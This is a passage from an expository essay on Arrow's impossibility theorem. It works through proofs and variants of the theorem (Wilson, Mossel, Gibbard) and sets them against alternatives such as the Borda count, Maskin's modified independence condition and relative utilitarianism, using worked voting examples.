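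Neutrality is easier to accept where the options don't obviously favour particular people, as with a list of possible public works, and Pearce allows that the theorem might apply there. Aanund Hylland raised a different doubt. With only one profile, a "dictator" is someone whose every strict preference is shared by the group, and a person can meet that definition in a democratic process just by happening to be on the winning side each time.

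### Welfarism

Neutrality conditions express welfarism, the view that only people's preferences or levels of utility count when we compare social states. A welfarist cannot take account of equality or rights unless they affect what people prefer or how well off they are. In Arrow's framework, which uses only rankings, strong neutrality expresses this view.

Pairwise independence alone does not imply welfarism, since it lets a society approve a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul and reject one from poor Peter to rich Paul.

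Once we combine pairwise independence with Arrow's other conditions, however, this freedom disappears. Let S be the state in which Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and T the result of transferring some of Peter's money to Paul. In S\*, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and T\* is the result of transferring some of Peter's money to Paul all the same. Suppose society ranks T above S when Paul prefers T and Peter prefers S. The rule must also cover the following rankings, from best to worst:

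| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Paul | T\*, T, S, S\* |
| Peter | S, S\*, T\*, T |

Paul prefers T to S and Peter prefers S to T, so by pairwise independence society ranks T above S here too. Both men prefer T\* to T and S to S\*, so weak Pareto puts T\* above T and S above S\*. By transitivity, T\* is above S\*. Paul prefers T\* to S\* and Peter prefers S\* to T\*, so pairwise independence requires society to rank T\* above S\* whenever they disagree in this way. Society therefore has to approve taking from the poor man to give to the rich one.

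Paul puts S above S\*, so he would rather be poor than rich. People who care only about their own wealth would never have these rankings, so one could object that the rule need not cover them. This restriction does not remove the general problem, because versions of Arrow's theorem also hold for the self-interested preferences that economists usually assume. Sen concluded that objections to neutrality, and to the conditions that lead to it, apply to Arrow's original theorem as well as to the single-profile versions. Samuelson did not draw this conclusion. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, he praised pairwise independence while dismissing neutrality.

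Parks claimed that a function of Bergson and Samuelson's kind must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer with a function that neither compares utilities nor is dictatorial, based on a sketch by Samuelson and on work on fair division by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. Suppose Ruth and Sam have ten apples and ten pears to share. For each person, we find the number n for which they would consider n apples and n pears exactly as good as their share. The division's score is the lower of the two numbers, and a higher score is better.

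| Division | Ruth's share | Sam's share | Score at first | Score after Sam's tastes change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 8 pears | 5 | 3 |
| *y* | 4 apples, 4 pears | 6 apples, 6 pears | 4 | 4 |

At first, both people value apples and pears equally, so under *x* each has a share as good as five of each fruit. Ruth prefers *x* and Sam prefers *y*. Then Sam comes to value one apple as much as five pears. His share under *x* is now only as good to him as three of each fruit, and the function now ranks *y* above *x*. This reversal violates pairwise independence, because neither person's preference between *x* and *y* has changed. But it makes sense, because *x* now leaves Sam with much less of what he wants. The function responds to this using only his rankings of bundles of fruit, with no measure of how strongly he feels.

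### What a sympathetic observer would want to know

Pearce generalises this kind of reason into an argument that a rational judge of social welfare has to violate pairwise independence. He imagines an observer who wants to do well by the members but initially doesn't know how they feel about the options. She considers many possible states, each of which specifies what every option would be like for every member, and she gives each option *x* a value *u*ₛ(*x*) in each state *s*. When she learns the members' rankings, she discards the states that do not fit them and ranks the options by their total value in the states that remain:

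V(*x*) = Σ *u*ₛ(*x*), summed over the remaining states.

This gives her a complete and transitive ranking for every profile. If all the members prefer *x* to *y*, they do so in every remaining state. Since she is sympathetic, she gives *x* the higher value in each, so V(*x*) is greater than V(*y*) and weak Pareto holds. If someone numbers the members at random before she sees their rankings, she has to treat them alike, so she cannot make any of them a dictator. With three or more options, Arrow's theorem then implies that she violates pairwise independence, which means that information about other options must sometimes affect how she ranks *x* and *y*.

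Pearce goes further and calls satisfying the condition "evidence of irrationality", but his argument doesn't quite establish this. An observer who thinks it right to defer to one member in everything can consistently satisfy pairwise independence, and Pearce accepts that logic alone doesn't rule her out. For the impartial observer, the theorem shows only that the extra information matters for at least one pair of options. It doesn't show that the information matters for every pair, or that the Borda count uses it well. Sen had expressed the same doubt about counting places in a ranking, since several options may fit into a small gap between *x* and *y*, and a large gap may be empty because nobody proposed anything to fill it. Still, if a judge can be consistent, impartial and respectful of unanimous preferences only by violating pairwise independence, then rationality can't require pairwise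 independence.

The judgment of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, makes this easier to see. Two women each claim a baby, and Solomon adds the option of cutting it in half. One woman would rather let her rival have the baby than see it killed, while the other would rather see it killed. Solomon gives the baby to the woman who would spare it. If their attitudes to the killing were reversed, he would give it to her rival, even though each woman would still prefer having the baby to losing it to the other. He can infer who ought to have the child from their views on an option that nobody should choose. In the biblical story, the threat also makes the women reveal their preferences, but those preferences would be just as useful if he already knew them.

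New facts can also change a judgment while every ranking stays the same. In another of Pearce's examples, he has to choose between options *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x* and one prefers *y*, so he favours *x*. He then learns that *x* would let each of the four choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child has a fatal illness that will be treated only under *y*. He switches to *y*, although no child's preference has changed. With only two options, pairwise independence requires no more than profile dependence, so the case challenges even profile dependence, the weaker condition.

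A defender of profile dependence can reply that the options were not the same before and after the news. "More toys" and "more toys, and a child dies" are different options, and Arrow's conditions don't require the group to treat them alike. Pearce anticipates this reply and changes the example so that the news is about the children's feelings. The four say they guess *x* would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says *x* would plunge her into a crisis from which she would probably never recover. We could save profile dependence by including these feelings in the description of the options, but then two situations would rarely count as having the same options, and the condition would rarely apply.

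A weaker version is that the group should change its ranking only if its members' preferences or some other relevant fact has changed. Few people would deny this, but it leaves open which facts are relevant. In many groups that question seldom comes up, because the members who learn a new fact are also the ones whose rankings count. If the kindergarten's parents learned before voting that a child would die under *x*, most of them would change their own rankings.

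## Arrow's theorem, proved one change at a time

Of the five procedures compared earlier, only copying one member's ranking satisfied every condition. Arrow's theorem explains why. In its 1963 form, it applies to any aggregation rule that covers every profile of three or more options:

> If the rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence, then some member is a dictator.

With only two options, majority voting satisfies both conditions and has no dictator. With three or more, the rules that satisfy both conditions are exactly the dictatorships, which is how Feys and Hansen (2019) state the theorem in *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument*. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tove rank three applicants, and neither their rankings nor the group's may contain ties. There are 216 profiles and six possible group rankings for each, which makes about 10¹⁶⁸ aggregation rules. Exactly three of these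 satisfy both conditions, one that always copies Ruth's ranking, one that copies Sam's and one that copies Tove's.

In his own proof, Arrow first showed that some member could settle at least one issue, and then that this member could settle every issue. Salvador Barberà shortened the first part in 1980 by looking for a "pivotal" member, one whose change of mind alters the group's ranking in at least one situation. The proof below, from *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005), uses a member who can move an option from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. It works for any number of members. A, B and C can be any three options, and there may be others.

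### An option that everyone puts first or last

Suppose every member ranks B either first or last, with no ties for that place, though some may rank it first and others last. Then the group must also rank B first or last.

To prove this, suppose it does not. Then the group ranks some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some option C. We can choose A and C to be different, because an option that ties with B can fill either role and a third option can fill the other. Now let every member who does not already prefer C to A move C to just above A. Nobody moves C past B, because B is at one end of every ranking. Every member therefore ranks A against B, and B against C, as before, so by pairwise independence the group does too. By transitivity, the group ranks A at least as high as C. But every member now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group must also prefer C to A,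 which is a contradiction.

The Borda count avoids the contradiction because it violates pairwise independence. Suppose Ruth and Sam are the only members, Ruth ranks B, A, C and Sam ranks A, C, B. A has three points, B two and C one, so B is in the middle although both members put it at an end. If both then move C above A, C has three points, B two and A one. The group used to rank A above B and B above C, and it now ranks each pair the other way, although neither member has changed their mind about either pair.

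### The member at whom the group flips

Next, take a profile in which every member ranks B last. The group must then rank B last too, by weak Pareto. The members now move B from last place to first, one at a time, and change nothing else. After the last member's move, the group must rank B first, again by weak Pareto. At every stage in between, each member has B first or last, so the group must too. B therefore has to jump from last place to first in the group's ranking when one particular member moves it.

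We call this member Sam. Ruth stands for everyone who moved B before him, and Tove for everyone who has yet to move it. If Sam is the first or last to move, one of these groups is empty, but the argument is the same.

This step uses pairwise independence only by relying on the previous step. Under the Borda count, B would rise gradually. If all three members start with the ranking A, C, B, the totals are A 6, C 3 and B 0. When Ruth moves B to the top of her ranking, B ties with C at two points. When Sam does the same, B ties with A at four, and when Tove does, B comes first.

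### Why this member decides everything

Consider any profile in which Sam prefers A to C, however the other members rank the two. We want to show that the group prefers A to C.

We change this profile by moving only B. Ruth puts it first, Tove puts it last and Sam puts it between A and C. The table compares the result, called the test profile, with the profiles before and after Sam's earlier move.

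| Profile | Ruth | Sam | Tove | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Sam moves B | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| Just after Sam moves B | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test profile | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

At the test profile, Ruth prefers B to A, while Sam and Tove prefer A to B. They ranked A and B the same way just before Sam's move, when the group ranked B last, so by pairwise independence the group puts A above B here too. Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Tove prefers C to B. They ranked B and C the same way just after Sam's move, when the group ranked B first, so by pairwise independence the group puts B above C here too. By transitivity, it puts A above C.

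Moving B did not change anyone's order of A and C, so by pairwise independence the group must also prefer A to C at the profile we started from. The first two uses of the condition let us draw conclusions about the test profile from the group's rankings before and after Sam's move. Without this third use, we would know only that the group follows Sam's preference between A and C when the other members put B at one end of their rankings.

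Sam therefore decides every pair that does not include B. To cover a pair that does, such as A and B, we repeat the argument with C in B's place. This gives us a member who decides every pair that does not include C, including A and B. That member must be Sam, because the group switched from A above B to B above A when he moved B from last to first and nobody else changed anything. If someone else decided between A and B, the group could not have switched. The same reasoning applies to B and any other option, so Sam is a dictator.

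Sam's power doesn't depend on his place in the queue. Two dictators might disagree, so a rule can't have more than one, and the argument therefore finds Sam whatever order the members move in.

Majority voting satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence but fails at the step where the proof uses transitivity. With three members, B jumps to the top of the group's ranking when the second member, Sam, moves it to the top of his own. If Ruth and Tove both prefer C to A, then at the test profile Ruth ranks B over C over A, Sam ranks A over B over C, and Tove ranks C over A over B. Majorities put A above B and B above C, as the proof requires, but they also put C above A. These are the rankings in Condorcet's cycle, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) derives the whole theorem from this connection.

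### When the dictator is indifferent

A dictator's strict preferences bind the group, but the dictator may be indifferent between some options. In *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, Mossel and Tamuz (2018) give the example of a company that ranks four options, with its chief executive as dictator. If she is indifferent between *x* and *y*, another executive chooses, and if he is indifferent too, *x* is ranked above *y*. If she is indifferent between *z* and *w*, the other employees take a majority vote.

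She can't delegate arbitrarily, because if she is indifferent among *x*, *y* and *z* and lets a different person decide each pair, their answers may form a cycle. Mossel and Tamuz show that the rules satisfying Arrow's conditions are all hierarchies of this kind, in which each pair has a chain of command and the same person is first in every chain. A chain can end in a majority vote between two options only if their place among the other options is already fixed.

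### Wilson's theorem

Weak Pareto appears in the proof three times, so it might seem to share the blame for the result. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson showed that the theorem hardly needs it. He replaced it with a weak form of non-imposition, which requires only that there be no two options of which the group strictly prefers the same one at every profile. With three or more options, this condition and pairwise independence leave three possibilities:

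- The group has a dictator.
- The group has an inverse dictator, a member whose every strict preference it reverses.
- The group is indifferent between all options at every profile.

Non-imposition as defined earlier requires strict preferences, so it rules out universal indifference and leaves only a dictator or an inverse dictator. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, credit this version of the theorem jointly to Wilson and Yasusuke Murakami. Arrow concluded in 1950 that satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial". He did not need to mention inverse dictators because positive association rules them out.

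Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, gives a short argument for the case where neither the members nor the group can be indifferent. Suppose that Ruth's opinion sometimes decides how the group ranks A and B, and that Sam's sometimes decides how it ranks B and C. We can combine the two situations in one profile. Everyone except Ruth orders A and B so that her opinion is decisive, and everyone except Sam orders B and C so that his is. In Ruth's ranking, we put C above both A and B or below both, so that she can swap A and B without changing anything else. In everyone else's ranking, we put A above both B and C or below both, so that Sam can swap B and C.

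Neither swap changes anyone's order of A and C, so by pairwise independence the group's order of A and C stays the same whether or not Ruth and Sam make their swaps. If the group ranks C above A, Ruth can make it rank A above B and Sam can make it rank B above C, which produces a cycle. If the group ranks A above C, they can produce the opposite cycle. So a rule that always gives a ranking can't let two people influence two pairs that share an option. This argument does not use weak Pareto.

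It leads Mossel to describe every rule that satisfies pairwise independence, with or without non-imposition. Under any such rule, the options fall into blocks that the group always ranks in the same order. Within a block of three or more options, the group copies or reverses one member's ranking, and different blocks can have different dictators. Within a block of two, any rule that sometimes favours each option works, such as majority voting.

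Some of these rules can seem reasonable. Suppose A and B already work for the organisation and C and D don't. The hiring committee could always rank A and B above C and D, and take a majority vote within each pair. The members would have equal influence, and the committee would never reverse its ranking of two applicants unless someone had changed their mind about those two. But the committee would choose A over C even if all three members preferred C.

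Mossel's description lets us count the rules for three members and three applicants when nobody can declare a tie.

| Conditions | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| None | About 10¹⁶⁸ |
| Weak Pareto | More than 10¹²⁴ |
| Pairwise independence | 1,536 |
| Pairwise independence and non-imposition | 6 |
| Pairwise independence and weak Pareto | 3 |

Of the 1,536 rules that satisfy pairwise independence, six never change the group's ranking, three copy one member's ranking, and three reverse one member's ranking. The other 1,524 always put one particular applicant first, or always last, and let the members influence only the order of the other two. So if a group accepts pairwise independence and wants either order of every pair to be possible, it must copy one member's ranking or reverse one, and weak Pareto only rules out the reversal. Pairwise independence is therefore responsible for nearly all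 of the impossibility. These counts do not measure how much a group loses by accepting either condition, because most of the rules that satisfy weak Pareto are absurd.

Some rules satisfy pairwise independence and give a ranking almost every time. Suppose ten members rank A, B and C, and the group keeps alphabetical order for each pair unless all ten prefer the reverse. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence, and has no dictator. It produces a cycle when, for example, everyone prefers C to A but the members disagree about the other two pairs. If all profiles without ties are equally likely, cycles occur less than once in a thousand. However, the group's ranking is nearly always alphabetical. According to Mossel and Tamuz, any rule that satisfies pairwise independence and rarely produces a cycle has a similar flaw, at least for rankings without ties. At most profiles, it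 agrees with one of the rules in Mossel's description, which satisfy pairwise independence and never produce a cycle.

### Restricting the profiles

The theorem may not apply if members would never hold some of the rankings used in the proof. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a common pattern, single-peaked preferences, under which majority voting produces no cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

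Suppose the hiring committee has to choose a starting salary of 40,000, 50,000 or 60,000 pounds.

| | Ranking of salaries, in thousands of pounds |
|---|---|
| Ruth | 40, 50, 60 |
| Sam | 50, 60, 40 |
| Tove | 60, 50, 40 |

Sam and Tove prefer both 50 and 60 to 40, and Ruth and Sam prefer 50 to 60, so the committee ranks the salaries 50, 60, 40. A cycle would require each salary to be somebody's last choice, as each applicant was in Condorcet's example, but nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle salary last.

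With an odd number of members and no ties, this works for any number of options on the line. If we order the members by their favourite option, the middle member's favourite (here Sam's) beats any lower option, because Sam and everyone with a higher favourite prefer it. It beats any higher option for the corresponding reason. Preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so we can find the winner among those in the same way and continue until we have ranked them all. Each comparison is a majority vote between two options, so pairwise independence also holds.

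The proof of Arrow's theorem fails here because it requires changes in ranking that the members can't make. Ruth must be able to put B first and still rank A and C either way. If B is 40, putting it first means she must prefer 50 to 60. If B is 50, nobody can rank it last at the start.

A group has to rule out a lot to escape the theorem this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof needs only three options that the members might rank in any order. Three such options among a hundred are enough to block this escape, even if the other 97 lie on a line. It also isn't enough for the members to be predictable. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tove are dividing a cake into twelve slices and each cares only about their own share.

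| Division | Ruth | Sam | Tove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| *y* | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| *z* | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Sam and Tove prefer *y* to *x*, Ruth and Tove prefer *z* to *y*, and Ruth and Sam prefer *x* to *z*. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though we know exactly what each of them wants.

Holliday and Kelley object that restricting the profiles doesn't solve the practical problem for elections. A constitution can't declare no result just because the ballots fail a mathematical condition. It could provide a second procedure for such cases, but the combined rule would then cover every profile, so Arrow's theorem would apply to it. The restriction is more useful for describing groups whose members do think along one dimension. Such a group can use majority voting without trouble, although nothing guarantees that its members will continue to think that way.

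When a rule covers only some profiles, the ban on dictators may also exclude harmless rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a conformist named Zelig who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, he and his neighbour always agree, so the committee shares every strict preference Zelig has. He is a dictator by Arrow's definition, though he only follows other people. A dictator can't be a mere follower when the rule covers every profile, because in some profiles everyone else disagrees with him.

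### Weakening transitivity

The other way to keep pairwise independence is to weaken the requirements on the group's ranking. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014, first written in 1969) examines the philosopher Frederic Schick's proposal that a group's indifference need not be transitive. The group's strict preferences would still be transitive, but it could prefer A to B while being indifferent between A and C and between C and B.

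This blocks the first step of Geanakoplos's proof, which combined two weak preferences that might both have been ties. B no longer has to jump from last place to first when a single member moves it. Suppose the committee prefers one option to another only when all three members do, and otherwise declares a tie. After Ruth moves B from last to first, B ties with everything. It still does after Sam moves it, and it takes first place only after Tove does too. Nobody is a dictator, but Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind has an oligarchy, the inner circle described earlier, and that the group is indifferent whenever the oligarchs' strict preferences conflict.

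To see where the oligarchy comes from, suppose that any two members of the committee can carry an issue on which they agree, as under majority voting. Ruth ranks C, A, B, Sam ranks A, B, C and Tove ranks B, C, A. Ruth and Sam carry A over B, and Sam and Tove carry B over C. Because strict preference is transitive, the group must then prefer A to C, although only Sam does. By pairwise independence, he can carry A over C whenever the other two oppose him, and an argument like the one about Peter and Paul extends this power to all pairs. In general, if each of two sets of members can carry every issue, so can the members who belong to both. Taking such overlaps repeatedly leads to the oligarchy, the smallest set that can carry every issue, which is part of every other set that can.

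Each oligarch also has a veto. Suppose Ruth is an oligarch and prefers A to B, but the group prefers B to A. Without changing anyone's order of A and B, we can place C between A and B in Ruth's ranking and at the top of everyone else's. All the members then prefer C to B, so the group does too. Since the group still prefers B to A, it must prefer C to A. The others have now carried C over A against Ruth, so they could carry every issue without her. This is impossible, because an oligarch belongs to every set that can carry every issue.

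A group can choose the size of its oligarchy, but a larger oligarchy leads to more ties. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If there are ten oligarchs and none is indifferent between two options, the group strictly prefers one option only when all ten prefer it.

We can weaken the requirement further by asking only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. The group may then prefer A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. This allows rules that give nobody special powers. For example, with four options and no indifferent members, the group could prefer one option to another only if more than three quarters of the members do. A cycle among four options has at most four links, and fewer than a quarter of the members would disagree with each link. At least one member would therefore agree with the whole cycle, which is impossible because every member's ranking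 is transitive.

The required majority grows with the number of options, to more than nine tenths for ten options. Vetoes also remain, though small groups rather than individuals may hold them. Holliday and Kelley describe a result that Blau and Deb proved in 1977. It applies to rules that avoid cycles, satisfy pairwise independence, treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If we divide the members into no more blocs than there are options, at least one bloc can veto any group preference that all its members oppose. With four options and a thousand voters, for example, at least one of any four blocs of 250 has this veto. When there are at least as many options as members, each bloc can be a single person, so some individual has a veto.

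A committee might also decline to compare options its members disagree about, as Ruth and Sam did with their weekly meeting. Holliday and Kelley accept that vetoes may suit a small committee that values unanimity and can achieve it. For large electorates, where some conflict is certain, they conclude that pairwise independence has to be abandoned.

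## Rules that use more than the members' views on the question at hand

A group that gives up pairwise independence has to decide what else may affect its ranking of two options. The Borda count also uses the rest of each member's ranking. Suppose five members rank three options, and an option gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a last.

| | Three members | Two members | A's points | B's points | C's points |
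|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Later | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Two members have moved C above A, and B has overtaken A in the group's ranking. All five still rank A against B as they did before, and three of them still put A first. Those three can complain that the other two already preferred B to A, and that a new opinion about C should not give that preference more weight.

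Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a blog post, defends the Borda count by arguing that votes on pairs discard information, so a system that uses only those votes can't distinguish rational voters from irrational ones. In Condorcet's cycle, for example, the majorities come from three members with consistent rankings. Two confused members who each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, together with a third who has the opposite preferences, would produce the same results. We would need the full rankings to tell the two groups apart. This doesn't yet show that opinions about C have any bearing on how the group should rank A and B.

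### Strength of preference

The economist Eric Maskin argues that they do. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he imagines an outside spectator who sees the members' rankings and wants to know how strong their preferences are. Before seeing the rankings, she has no reason to treat the options differently, so whatever a member's three utility levels are, she considers each equally likely to belong to any of the options.

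Suppose a member's three levels are 10, 6 and 0. If the member ranks the options B, C, A, then B is worth 10 and A is worth 0, so the difference between them is 10. The difference is only 4 if the ranking is B, A, C, and 6 if it is C, B, A. Whatever the numbers are, the gap between the top and the bottom is larger than the gap between neighbours. The spectator should therefore expect a stronger preference for B over A when C lies between them. She can't tell whether the preference is stronger with C above both or below both, because levels of 10, 4 and 0 would reverse the order of the two smaller gaps. Maskin argues that, without further assumptions, nothing else about strength can be inferred from rankings.

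His modified independence condition permits this inference. If every member ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, and places the same number of options between them in both, the group must rank *x* against *y* the same way in both. In the example above, two members at first ranked nothing between B and A and later ranked C between them, so the condition allows the group to reverse its ranking. It allows the hiring committee's reversal for the same reason.

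The condition still excludes many familiar voting rules. Maskin gives an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If the middle group then moves Rubio from first place to last, Kasich has 60 per cent of the first places and wins. Rubio is not between the other two in that group's ranking before or after the move, so modified independence requires Kasich and Trump to be ranked in the same order in both cases, and counting first places violates it.

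Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, fails in a similar way. If the second and third groups swap sizes, instant-runoff voting eliminates Kasich and elects Trump in the first case, but elects Kasich once Rubio is last. The Borda count puts Kasich first throughout.

### Why the conditions lead to the Borda count

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and the other conditions in the table below. Together, these conditions imply weak Pareto and the absence of a dictator. For each condition, he also gives a rule that violates it but satisfies all the others.

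| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule covers every profile | Majority vote on each pair |
| Modified independence | As above | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Exchanging members' rankings makes no difference | A Borda count that gives some members extra weight |
| Neutrality | Renaming the options only renames the result | A Borda count that gives one option bonus points |
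| Positive responsiveness | Raising *x* relative to *y* never hurts *x* against *y*, and breaks a tie if a member switches to *x* | Declaring all options tied |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups get the same ranking, without ties, its top option also comes first when they combine | A rule devised by Gabriel Gendler for three options |
| Continuity | If the group ranks *x* at least as high as *y* at profiles ever closer to a given one, it does so there too | The Borda count, altered at certain tied profiles |

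Neutrality here is weaker than the strong neutrality discussed earlier, since it lets the rest of each ranking count.

In the running example, the conditions determine how the group ranks A and B at the first profile, where every member ranks A and B next to each other and C last. If half the members ranked ABC and half BAC, A and B would have to tie, because swapping the names A and B would only swap two equal halves of the group. Since three fifths, more than half, actually rank ABC, A beats B by positive responsiveness.

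The second profile contains the rankings ABC and BCA. To find the point at which A and B tie, we start with a group divided equally among ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose the rule put A above B there. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by neutrality and anonymity the rule must also put B above C. Renaming once more puts C above A, which completes a cycle. The rule can't put B above A either, for the same reason, so A and B must tie.

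Members who rank CAB and members who rank ABC both put A directly above B. By modified independence, we can replace every CAB with ABC without affecting the group's order of A and B. A and B therefore still tie when two thirds of the members rank ABC and one third rank BCA. In the example only three fifths rank ABC, which is less than two thirds, so B wins.

When two members placed C between B and A, the share of members A needed rose from one half to two thirds. The Borda count gives the same thresholds, because a member's preference for one option over another is worth one point if the two are adjacent in that member's ranking and two points if they are two places apart. To extend the result to other profiles, Maskin divides each Borda tie into parts that similar symmetry arguments can handle, then recombines the parts using ranking consistency and continuity.

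His argument also has an odd consequence for groups whose members can hold only the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle. In those rankings, the order of two options determines how many other options lie between them, so modified independence and pairwise independence impose the same requirement. For these groups, the Borda count never reverses the group's ranking of A and B unless a member changes how they rank the two, while majority voting can produce a cycle.

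Maskin assumes a continuum of voters, so that a group can be divided in any proportion and exact ties always exist. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's result to finite groups by adding a condition that a small change in voters' preferences must not affect the outcome too much. Modified independence alone does not single out the Borda count, because other rules also satisfy it. Gendler (2024) studies these rules in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

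### When the evidence misleads

The spectator's inference depends on her not knowing why the members changed their rankings. Suppose the two members who prefer B originally valued B at 10, A at 6 and C at 0. They then learn something good about C and raise its value to 8. Their ranking changes from BAC to BCA, but they still value B at 10 and A at 6, so their preference for B over A is no stronger than before, but the count gives it twice the weight. The average case may be the best guide for a group that knows only the rankings, but a group that has heard its members' reasons often has a better one.

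The options may also be related in ways that the spectator assumes they are not. At the second profile, all five members rank C immediately below B, as we would expect if C is a slightly worse version of B, such as a deputy standing on the same programme. In that case, C's position between B and A shows very little about how strongly anyone prefers B to A. Yet A would win by three votes to two without C, so B's supporters could win the election by nominating the deputy.

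Maskin holds that his condition prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result when some voters move them from last place to first. Nobody puts C first, so C is not a spoiler in this sense, though A's supporters may not find the distinction important. Maskin's best defence is that a group chooses its rule long before it knows the options, when it has no reason to expect one pair to be more alike than another. That may justify the inference as a general policy, but it does not protect the group from people who nominate candidates once they know the rule.

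Another difficulty is that the Borda count involves comparisons between people, since one member who ranks *x* two places above *y* exactly offsets two members who rank *y* one place above *x*. Maskin acknowledges this and points out that none of his conditions refers to such comparisons, which emerge only when all the conditions apply together. With three options, his spectator could defend this two-to-one ratio as an average. For example, utility levels of 10, 6 and 0 have gaps of 4 and 6 between neighbours, which average 5, half the full range. But she must also assume that, as far as she can tell, one member's range of feeling is as wide as another's. Her evidence about strength of feeling comes from each person's own ranking, which does not show how that person's feelings compare with anyone else's.

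### Adding up utilities

Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social decisions. If we could measure the strength of people's preferences on a common scale, we could add up their utilities and rank the options by the totals.

| | Ruth | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B, at first | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B, later | 4 | 12 | 16 |

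Ruth prefers A and Sam prefers B throughout, but the group's ranking changes because Sam comes to care much more about getting B. No third option is involved, so this reversal violates profile dependence as well as pairwise independence. A utilitarian would answer that Sam's attitude has changed, even if his ranking has not, and that the group's ranking should reflect that change.

The sum of utilities does satisfy a version of the constraint. If no member's utility from A or B changes, neither total changes, so the group's ranking of the two stays the same, whatever the members think of C. A utilitarian can agree with A's supporters in the Borda example that C is irrelevant, but deny that only people's rankings of A and B matter.

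The common scale is hard to find. If we multiply Sam's original numbers by four, he values A at 12 and B at 20, and B now has the higher total, 24 to 22. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, including the gambles he would accept, so we can't determine from his choices which set to use. Arrow rejected all comparisons of welfare between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen replied that the need for them depends on what the group ranking is for. Using only the members' rankings may be reasonable in an election, but a planner who wants to know which policy is better for people may need to compare their levels of welfare, or what they are able to do and be.

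Maskin doubts that we can obtain such measurements. If Sam claims to prefer B to A, we can offer him the choice and see what he takes, but we know of no similar test of how strongly he prefers it. Gambles reveal his attitude to risk rather than the strength of his preference, and that attitude may not matter when the group's decision involves no risk. People would also have a reason to exaggerate. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by misreporting a ranking, but Sam could gain by reporting that B is worth 1,000 to him.

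### A scale that depends on the options

Some economists use a method called relative utilitarianism, which avoids the question of how strongly people feel by giving everyone the same range. They set each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, use gambles to place the others in between, and add up everyone's values for each option. If Sam is indifferent between B and an even chance of his best or worst option, he values B at 0.5. Economists using this method must decide which options to include when looking for each person's best and worst.

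Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish the menu, which contains the options available now, from the setting, which contains every option that might be available on some occasion. They argue that Arrow imposed two restrictions. The first is that the group's ranking of the options on the menu cannot depend on preferences about options outside it. The second is that removing an option from the menu cannot change the ranking of those that remain. Arrow stated the first as a condition but only assumed the second. Together, the two restrictions imply pairwise independence.

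Peitler and Schlag keep one restriction at a time and weaken the other so that it applies only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if every member considers it exactly as good as some lottery over them, which means that no member ranks it above that member's best option in the set or below the worst. They also require strong Pareto, equal treatment of members, and consistent group preferences about lotteries.

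| Restriction kept in full | Restriction weakened | Resulting scale for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences about options outside the menu don't matter | Removing an option doesn't matter if it is comparable to those that remain | From worst to best on the menu |
| Removing an option doesn't matter | Preferences about an option outside the menu don't matter if it is comparable to the other options | From worst to best in the setting |

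In both cases the group must add up the members' scaled utilities. The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, under which the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the remaining conditions make the weights equal. The result holds if a group of *n* members has at least 2*n* + 4 options (ten for a group of three). With fewer than 2*n* + 1 options, other rules also satisfy the conditions.

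Each rule allows a kind of reversal that the other rules out. The example below has too few numbers for the theorem to apply, but it shows how the two scales work.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three members | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of two members | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4.7 | 0 |

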